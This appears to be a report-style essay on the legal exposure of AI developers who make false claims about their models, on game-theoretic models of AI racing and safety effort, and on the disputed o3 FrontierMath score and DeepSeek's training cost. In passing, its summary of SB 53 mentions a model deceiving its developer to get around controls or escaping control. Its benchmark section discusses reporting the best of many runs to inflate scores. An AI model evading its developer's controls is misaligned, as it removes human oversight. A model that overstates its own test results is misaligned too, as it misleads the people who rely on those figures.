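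Securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement, so Sporkin, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), went too far when he insisted that even truthful preannouncements would violate the securities laws. But securities law reaches much further than antitrust law here. It protects people who buy and sell a company's shares, however many competitors the company has, and its general ban on fraud applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

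Suppose a developer that is raising money says its new model solves 80% of the problems on a test, when its own staff measured 60%. The law punishes this misstatement only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A 20-point gap would qualify on a test that customers use to choose between models, but might not on an obscure one. The law also covers half-truths. If the model reached 80% only when staff picked the best of 50 attempts, a company that leaves this out may be misleading investors with an accurate number. Complete silence is usually safe. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that the main antifraud rule does not punish it, although other rules may require a company to speak.

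The company must also have known that the statement was misleading, or have been reckless about it. Someone who copied the wrong figure from a spreadsheet has not committed fraud. Investors who sue have to describe facts that make intent at least as likely as any innocent explanation. They normally have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, which is a serious obstacle when the evidence is in the developer's test logs.

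A 1995 law gives forecasts special protection. Investors generally cannot win a suit over a listed company's forecast that its model will score 90% on a benchmark next year if the company labeled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The law doesn't protect claims about what the model scores today, and it doesn't restrict suits by the SEC. It also excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file regular reports with the SEC, though courts give some similar protection to any forecast with clear warnings. A stricter rule applies to AI companies' prospectuses, and a company can be liable under it for a material misstatement that it made innocently.

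Courts also ignore puffery, meaning praise too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. "The most advanced AI in the world" is puffery, while "80% on this test" is not. A cautious lawyer therefore has reason to cut specific figures and keep vague praise, which leaves outsiders with less to check. Statements of opinion are also hard to challenge. "We believe this model is too dangerous to release" is misleading only if the company doesn't believe it, or if it implies something untrue about the company's reasons.

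### The "AI washing" cases

The SEC has used these laws against "AI washing", or false claims about a company's use of AI. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) blames competitive pressure for the practice.

The first cases came in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed machine-learning capabilities it did not have. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations* dates these statements back to August 2019. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted guilt, according to Carrier Management (2024). Both cases relied on rules for investment advisers that do not require proof of intent, so they were easier to bring than an ordinary fraud case.

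Later cases had harsher consequences for individuals. In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital, which had told investors that AI ran its trading platform. Seward & Kissel (2024), a law firm, reported that the chief executive agreed to pay more than $460,000 and accepted a five-year ban from the securities industry, and that a board member paid $60,000. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did so by hand. The charges carry maximum sentences of 20 years.

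The Presto Automation case is the most like a dispute about a frontier model. Presto, a listed company, sold restaurants a voice system for taking orders. According to State of AI, a website that tracks such cases, the SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had failed to disclose that another company had developed the system, and that people had to step in far more often than investors had been led to think. Presto paid no fine. In October 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reported a suit at the other extreme, in which the SEC alleges that two shell companies took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors through an AI trading platform that did not exist.

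None of these defendants was a frontier developer, and most of the cases were about whether a company had the technology at all. It would be much harder to prove that a real model is worse than its maker says. The SEC may still bring such a case. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) noted that the interview identified no companies or filings. SEC staff had already said in June 2024 that they would consider whether a company had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects, but that statement created no new rule.

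SEC enforcement overall is shrinking. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency brought 348 actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, both down from the year before. Private suits may worry a large developer more than SEC enforcement does. Sneider's *AI-Washing Liability* (2026) cites a count of 53 AI-related class actions by mid-2025 and a median settlement of $11.5 million, about 50 times what Delphia paid.

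### California's SB 53 and the EU's incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

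The ban does not apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A safety team that sincerely trusts a badly designed test acts in good faith, but its statement about the results may still be unreasonable. This makes SB 53 stricter than ordinary securities fraud law, under which an honest but careless mistake is usually a defense.

Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. In the illustration of bluffing, a penalty too small to stop false announcements made them more convincing. SB 53 could have the same effect if people trust a developer's reassurances because lying is now illegal. But the law also raises the chance of exposure by protecting employees who report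 dangers to the authorities, and the damage to a developer's reputation from an investigation could hurt it far more than the fine.

SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces its text, also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

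So outsiders will not be able to compare a developer's public incident claim with what it told the state. Officials will, and if a developer describes a catastrophic danger more mildly to the public than it did to the office, its report would be evidence against it. But many incidents fall outside the duty to report. When a model breaks into another company's computers, as in the July 2026 episode over which California later sued OpenAI, nobody may be hurt and the damage may be far below $1 billion. The developer would then have to report the break-in only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and this had not happened in a test designed to provoke such deception.

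The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. EU officials must keep confidential information secret. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is much more than in California. The reporting duty does not regulate what a developer tells anyone other than the AI Office.

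### Three false statements

Suppose the executives of a large developer make three announcements about an unreleased model, knowing each one is false. They say the model solves 80% of the problems on a well-known test, when it solves 60%. They say it gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon, when their staff found that it does. And they say it is too dangerous to release, when their staff found it no more dangerous than models already on sale.

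| Law | Exaggerated score | Understated danger | Overstated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Applies only if the lie adds to market power | Applies only if the lie adds to market power | As for the others, and lobbying is largely exempt |
| Securities fraud | Strong case if investors care about the test | Good case if the danger threatens the business | Weak case, because the claim is partly opinion |
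| SB 53 | Applies only if the test measures a catastrophic danger | Applies directly | Applies on paper, but proof is difficult |
| EU incident duty | Does not apply | Applies only after a serious incident | Does not apply |

The law best covers cases where a developer understates a model's danger. SB 53 explicitly bans this, and the developer's own test results would be the evidence. Investors could also sue if the truth came out and the share price fell. The EU's duty adds little until the model has hurt someone, although the Commission can fine a developer for giving the Commission misleading answers.

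The exaggerated score is the claim most likely to lead to a penalty. It is specific and about the present, so the developer cannot defend it as puffery or as a protected forecast, and the SEC has several years of experience with inflated claims about AI. A developer that repeats the score in its advertising also risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing and, by Sneider's count, has brought more than a dozen AI cases since 2024. But if the developer never releases the model, the 60% will probably come to light only through an insider or a court order.

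Overstatements of danger are the hardest to punish. SB 53's wording covers false statements that overstate danger as well as those that understate it, but a developer can nearly always find some test result that made its alarm reasonable. People who never bought the product cannot complain as customers. Investors who took the warning as a sign of a powerful model might have lost money, but they would have to prove that executives did not believe what they said. If the developer used the warning to win rules that burden its rivals, antitrust law would probably not help the rivals, because US courts protect attempts to influence legislation even when they are deceptive.

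A developer that wants people to think an unreleased model is powerful therefore runs less legal risk by calling it frightening than by inventing a score. Legislators could close this gap by penalizing exaggerated warnings more heavily, but that would probably do more harm than good. False alarms waste money and attention, but they are less harmful than false reassurances, which can get people killed. Developers who feared being sued over a mistaken warning would also give fewer warnings, including accurate ones.

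## How news of a rival's progress changes safety effort

A developer that hears about a rival's progress may cut its safety effort to move faster. Researchers have modeled this decision since 2013 and have reached opposite conclusions about whether developers act more safely when they know more about each other.

### When everyone can see the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work cites. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

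A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a chance of about s − Δ of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone only if

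s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a narrow gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader would like to choose 0.6, but the follower could then win at a safety level of 0.5, and would prefer that to losing, which has an expected payoff of 0.3. With a wide gap of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

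News of a wide gap is therefore reassuring. But Armstrong and colleagues found that, averaged over all the gaps that might occur, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

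| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows nothing and cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. It also loses 0.01 of safety in the half of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams choose complete safety. Once the teams know each other's capabilities, a close follower can see that a small safety cut would win the race, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. The gap is narrow enough to force this in three-quarters of races.

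In the third row, teams are safer when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own, so more information isn't always worse. A weak team that knows only its own capability cuts safety heavily in case its rival is stronger, while a team that can see it has a clear lead doesn't need to.

Enmity affects safety as much as information does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to teams that promise to give away part of the winner's profits. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as highly as its own success, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. A leader with a gap of 0.1 then doubles its safety from 0.1 to 0.2.

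Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers can now test each other's released models and know roughly where they stand. The table's safest column, which assumes complete ignorance, therefore no longer applies to them, and the other two columns differ much less. The model also has each team choose its safety level once, so a team can't see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

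### Watching a rival slow down

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure all his competitors would join. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this remark and ask why developers with such preferences don't stop.

In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. As long as either firm continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Beyond a certain level of technology, each firm would rather stop if the other stopped too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither ever goes past this level, because the first firm to stop knows that its rival will follow.

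A firm that stops first loses more if its rival is slow to notice, because it falls behind while the danger continues. In one of the paper's numerical examples, stopping is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm if both stop at once, but only 0.74 times to a firm that stops alone and whose rival never notices. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times. If rivals take too long to notice a stop, two firms that expect each other to race forever will both keep racing.

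But "too long" in this example means more than 15 years on average, if time is measured in years. The example assumes a technology so dangerous (about one disaster a year) that even a remote prospect of ending the race is worth a lot. Slow detection would be a more serious obstacle if the danger were smaller.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive, the firms can still both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster, because each would rather keep going and check that the other has really stopped. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Faster news can therefore rule out an agreed stop without being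 fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down without stopping. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Danger arises only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together at speed g.

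The paper then supposes that firms keep new capabilities hidden until they deploy them. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps the pace builds a lead before the rival finds out. The rival can respond by racing too, but it will not catch up. The threat of that response deters secret racing only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

How quickly firms must learn of a rival's progress in order to keep to the pace of safety research depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of that research. In an example with invented numbers, firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capability can. A year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If being ahead of safety research brings an annual risk of disaster below 5%, the firms can't keep to its pace, however short the delay in learning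 of a rival's progress. At a 6% risk they can if the delay is less than about ten and a half months, and at 7.5% the limit rises to about 32 months. At 10% or more, they can keep to the pace with any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. They suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

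### Publishing the technique itself

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a more radical kind of openness. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each has two reasons to go too fast. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, because the other two labs bear the rest.

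In Gan's main example, three racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. They go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best share for all three, they would devote 0.06%, take 69 months, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

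Suppose instead that every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead of the others, so the prize no longer gives any lab a reason to hurry. Each lab's research also advances all three labs equally, so each has as much reason to worry about the danger as the whole industry does. The labs then slow to the pace that the common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

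This result depends on complete and immediate publication. Gan notes that a delay would restore part of the head start, that labs would have a reason to keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use what the labs published. The model also covers only the danger that developers lose control of their AI. It leaves out the danger that criminals might use a published method, which is one of the main arguments against open publication.

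The numbers are less reliable than the argument. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, which is still a large improvement. But the labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, which removes one of the main reasons real companies improve their products, so a pace as slow as 0.06% is hard to take literally.

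Gan also distinguishes publishing findings from monitoring safety work. In the model, audits that don't affect research speed, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, don't slow the race.

### Learning from a rival's release

A developer can also learn from what happens after a rival releases its product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this can make companies wait.

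Two firms each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the products are unsafe, and that they are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each of two periods when it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5. Two firms in the market at the same time share these gains and losses. The formulas give the following expected profits, with the early firm's profit first when only one releases now:

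| What the firms do | First firm keeps 80%, perfect tests | First firm keeps 70%, perfect tests | First firm keeps 55%, tests catch 85% of unsafe products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.30 each | 0.30 each | 0.30 each |
| Both wait | 0.40 each | 0.40 each | 0.26 each |
| One releases, one waits | 0.44 and 0.16 | 0.36 and 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.36 |

When the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both release too early and earn 0.30, although they would earn 0.40 if both waited. When the first firm keeps 70%, each firm prefers to do what it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to release early, both do, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out.

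In the last column, being first is worth little and the tests are imperfect, so each firm would rather let the other take the risk and learn from the result. Both wait and earn 0.26, although they would earn more if both released. The public may still be better off if both wait, because an unsafe product may harm society far more than the company pays in damages.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about different kinds of news. A developer can learn how capable its rival is, whether the rival is slowing down, how its technique works, or whether its product turned out to be safe.

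| Model | What rivals learn | What they can do with it | Effect of more or faster news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable each team is | Choose a safety level once | More danger than complete ignorance |
| *Racing to Ruin* | That a rival has stopped | Stop too | Usually less danger, but more at some levels of trust |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | How fast a rival has been going | Punish it by racing | Easier to keep a safe pace at moderate levels of danger |
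| Gan | The research findings themselves | Build on them immediately | Less danger |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether a released product is safe | Release or hold back their own | More reason to wait |

How news of a rival's progress affects a developer's safety effort depends mostly on whether the developer can respond. If it can choose its safety level only once, news that a rival is close behind gives it a reason to cut corners. If it can watch the rival and adjust, the same news can reassure it that the rival hasn't sped up. A developer that sees a rival's new capability only at launch is between these two cases, because it can respond but may be too late.

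Frontier developers mostly announce test scores, solved problems and new models. Rivals learn from these how capable a developer is, but very little about its safety effort or its willingness to slow down, and usually nothing about the technique. So the most common announcements give rivals the kind of news most likely to make a close race more dangerous. It would be much more useful for safety if an evaluator inside the company confirmed that the developer was keeping to an agreed pace, which the evaluator could do without publishing the developer's scores.

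### What people did in a race experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where each player chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

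Unsafe also paid more. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The loser did not face this risk.

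In a planned comparison, the researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% treatments in how often people chose Unsafe (t = −0.01, p = 1). A player's general attitude to risk did not predict Unsafe choices either. The prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can expect to earn 59 by always choosing Safe too, but about 99 by choosing Unsafe just once, even with a maximum risk of 90%.

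The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds by about a third (p = 0.048), but this result was not statistically significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence that people copy a reckless opponent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

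Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models, in races of two to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents and to being behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the likely payoff. Changing only the labels for the two choices also changed what models did later. These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, but they are a good reason to distrust simulations of AI races in which language models play the developers.

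### A false claim of being ahead

These papers study how developers behave when they have true information about a rival's progress and when they lack it. Any claim about the effect of a lie about progress is an inference from the papers' equations and assumes that the rival believes the lie.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that exaggerates its lead can make the race safer. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1 but claims to be ahead by 0.3. The follower expects the leader to choose a safety level of 0.6, sees no point in lowering its own safety enough to win, and chooses 0.3. The leader can then win with a safety level of almost 0.4. If the follower had known the true lead, the leader would have had to drop to 0.2. The exaggeration therefore cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to about 60%.

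A team that is 0.1 behind could also claim to be 0.3 ahead. Its rival would again choose a safety level of 0.3, and the lying team could win with just under 0.2. The chance of disaster would be about 80%, the same as without the lie, but the less capable team would win. Falsely claiming to be close behind is much worse. If a follower that is 0.3 behind convinces the leader that it is only 0.1 behind, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

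A false claim of being ahead has a different meaning in the models of mutual slowing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms advance at the same speed, so the claim matters mainly as a sign that the company will never stop. If the claim lowers a rival's trust far enough, racing until disaster becomes the only possible outcome. A company in that model would gain more from falsely claiming to have stopped, because a rival that believed the claim would also stop.

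In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company that claims to be ahead is in effect admitting that it has broken the agreed pace. If the companies keep to that pace only because each threatens to race if the other breaks it, the rival races in response, and a false claim to be ahead does as much harm as actual cheating. The false claim has no effect if the danger is so high that each company keeps to the pace whatever the other does.

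In Gan's main example, a lab that falsely claims to be a year ahead makes each of its two rivals think its own chance of winning the prize has fallen from 33% to about 22%. Arriving a month earlier is then worth about 6% less to them in the contest for the prize, so they slow down slightly. This example assumes the prize is three times the value that each lab has whether or not it wins. If the prize were nine times that value, the same lie would make arriving earlier worth about 4% more, and the rivals would speed up. If every lab published everything, the lie would fail because the lab would have no finding to support it.

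Choi and colleagues consider a false claim of imminent release the most relevant lie. It changes the outcome only in the middle column of the profit table. There, a rival that would have waited now prefers to release immediately and earn 0.30, because it expects to earn only 0.24 if it arrives second. The liar loses too, because it would have earned 0.40 if both had waited, but once the rival releases early, it does best by also releasing early and earning 0.30.

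The experiment suggests that a false claim about a rival's recklessness would do more harm than a false claim about its lead. If a player would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, believing that the opponent had just chosen Unsafe would raise that chance to about 65%. Believing that they were a step further behind the opponent would raise it to about 57%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who think they are far behind take fewer risks, while players who were behind in the experiment, if anything, took more. One reason may be that a disaster in the model ruins everyone, but a setback in the game ruined only the winner, so a losing player had little to fear from choosing Unsafe. A developer's response to a rival's announcement may therefore depend on which danger it fears. A developer that fears a catastrophe that would destroy its business whoever caused it may stop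 cutting corners when a rival is far ahead, but one that fears only lawsuits and embarrassment over its own product has more reason to gamble.

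## Two disputed numbers: OpenAI's o3 score and DeepSeek's training cost

In the winter of 2024–25, two numbers changed what many people believed about the AI race. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 could solve about a quarter of the problems on a very hard mathematics test. A month later, investors noticed a report by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that it had trained a competitive model for about $5.6 million. Many people drew false conclusions from both numbers, though nobody has shown that either was wrong.

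### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI presented o3 on the last of twelve days of holiday product announcements. Fortune (2024) reported that only safety researchers could apply to use it and that the company had not confirmed a public release date.

The mathematics test was FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that earlier models had solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 solved just over 25%. OpenAI's results also included a second, much lower score for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, put it at 10% or less and wrote that Epoch didn't know what the higher score meant. According to a TechCrunch article that Business Ghana republished, Mark Chen,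 OpenAI's senior vice president of research, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute", meaning that the model used an unusual amount of computing power while working on its answers.

OpenAI also announced scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and had been hard for AI models. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had scored 5%. At both levels, o3 produced about 56,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, so the extra computing went into more attempts, not longer ones. At the prices OpenAI later charged for a similar model, each puzzle cost about $27 at the lower level and $4,560 at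 the higher, compared with about $5 for a person to solve one.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the puzzles in the test's public training set. That set is meant for training, but ARC Prize had no score for a version of o3 that hadn't been trained on it, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the training had helped. ARC Prize still called the result "a genuine breakthrough" but said o3 was not artificial general intelligence.

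### Who owned the mathematics test

Epoch's paper on FrontierMath did not mention OpenAI until the day of the o3 announcement. In January 2025, a contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying for them. Many had assumed that no AI company would see the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions too, except for those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission, which it received only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell its mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

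Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had designed the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to general intelligence than it was.

A company can gain from having a test even if it never trains on it, because it can try many versions of a model and announce the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each has a 20% chance of solving each problem. On a set of 180 problems, their scores will differ by luck, and the best of the ten will score about 25%. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Glazer wrote in January that he personally believed the score, though Epoch had not yet verified it. A model that had memorized the answers also should not have needed so much extra computing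 to reach 25%.

### Lower scores for the released model

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch published its own test two days later. ARC Prize published *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) within the week.

| Test | Unreleased o3, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10% or less, and just over 25% | About 10% |
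| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort |

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that ARC Prize had introduced in March, the released model scored below 3%.

ARC Prize also tried the released model at its highest effort setting, where it finished only 37 of 100 puzzles but got 82% of those right. The puzzles it finished first were probably the easier ones, so ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard. ARC Prize had counted missing answers as wrong at medium effort, and by that rule the high-effort run would have scored about 30%. Someone advertising the model could have truthfully said that it solved 82% of the puzzles it completed.

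### How the gap could arise honestly

Part of the gap arose because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had shown in December, as the company confirmed to ARC Prize. The released model could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. Those changes are sensible for a product, but they can lower a test score. Calling both models o3 was misleading because people who had seen the December scores expected to get that model. ARC Prize now calls the first one "o3-preview".

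Using more computation at test time can also raise a score substantially without changing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always solves 8 problems out of 100, solves another 17 in 12% of its attempts, and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, it scores about 10%. If it instead makes a thousand attempts at each problem and submits its most common answer, it scores 25%, provided that its wrong answers to those 17 problems are so varied that none is as common as the right one. Glazer listed this kind of voting among the possible explanations for OpenAI's higher figure, and was fairly sure that no customer could get such performance from the model.

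The problems also differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a February 2025 set of 290. A score of 25% on the earlier set would mean 45 solved problems. If the later set kept all the earlier problems except any that Epoch had made public, a model that solved the same remaining problems but none of the new ones would have scored between 12% and 16%. Harder additions could therefore explain much of the fall from 25% to 10%, but probably not all of it.

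OpenAI's December statement was therefore selective, but it was more candid than its critics acknowledged, since the lower of its two scores was close to what Epoch later found. Still, the company must have known that people would repeat the higher score, 25%. The released o3 was a mild case of vaporware because it fell short of the model OpenAI had announced.

AI models have since far surpassed these scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a corrected version of FrontierMath in September 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the problems that June, so every score from 2024 and 2025 is based on a flawed set of problems.

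Test conditions are still disputed. On ARC-AGI-3, the current version of the puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness (the software tools around a model) and 63% with the standard one. Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed several scores on its launch page within hours. The FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was lowered from 87.8% to 78% and later raised to 83%. OpenAI said such results vary by a few points with the setup and that it was correcting them to give its best estimates.

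### What the $5.6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in late December 2024, put the cost of training V3, a general-purpose language model, at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and final tuning took 5,000. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

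The report states that this figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. *How DeepSeek Did It* says it also leaves out salaries, the cost of data and failed training runs. DeepSeek also improved V3's answers using a model from its R1 series, which it had designed for step-by-step reasoning. The $10,000 it counted for final tuning is very unlikely to include the cost of developing the R1 model.

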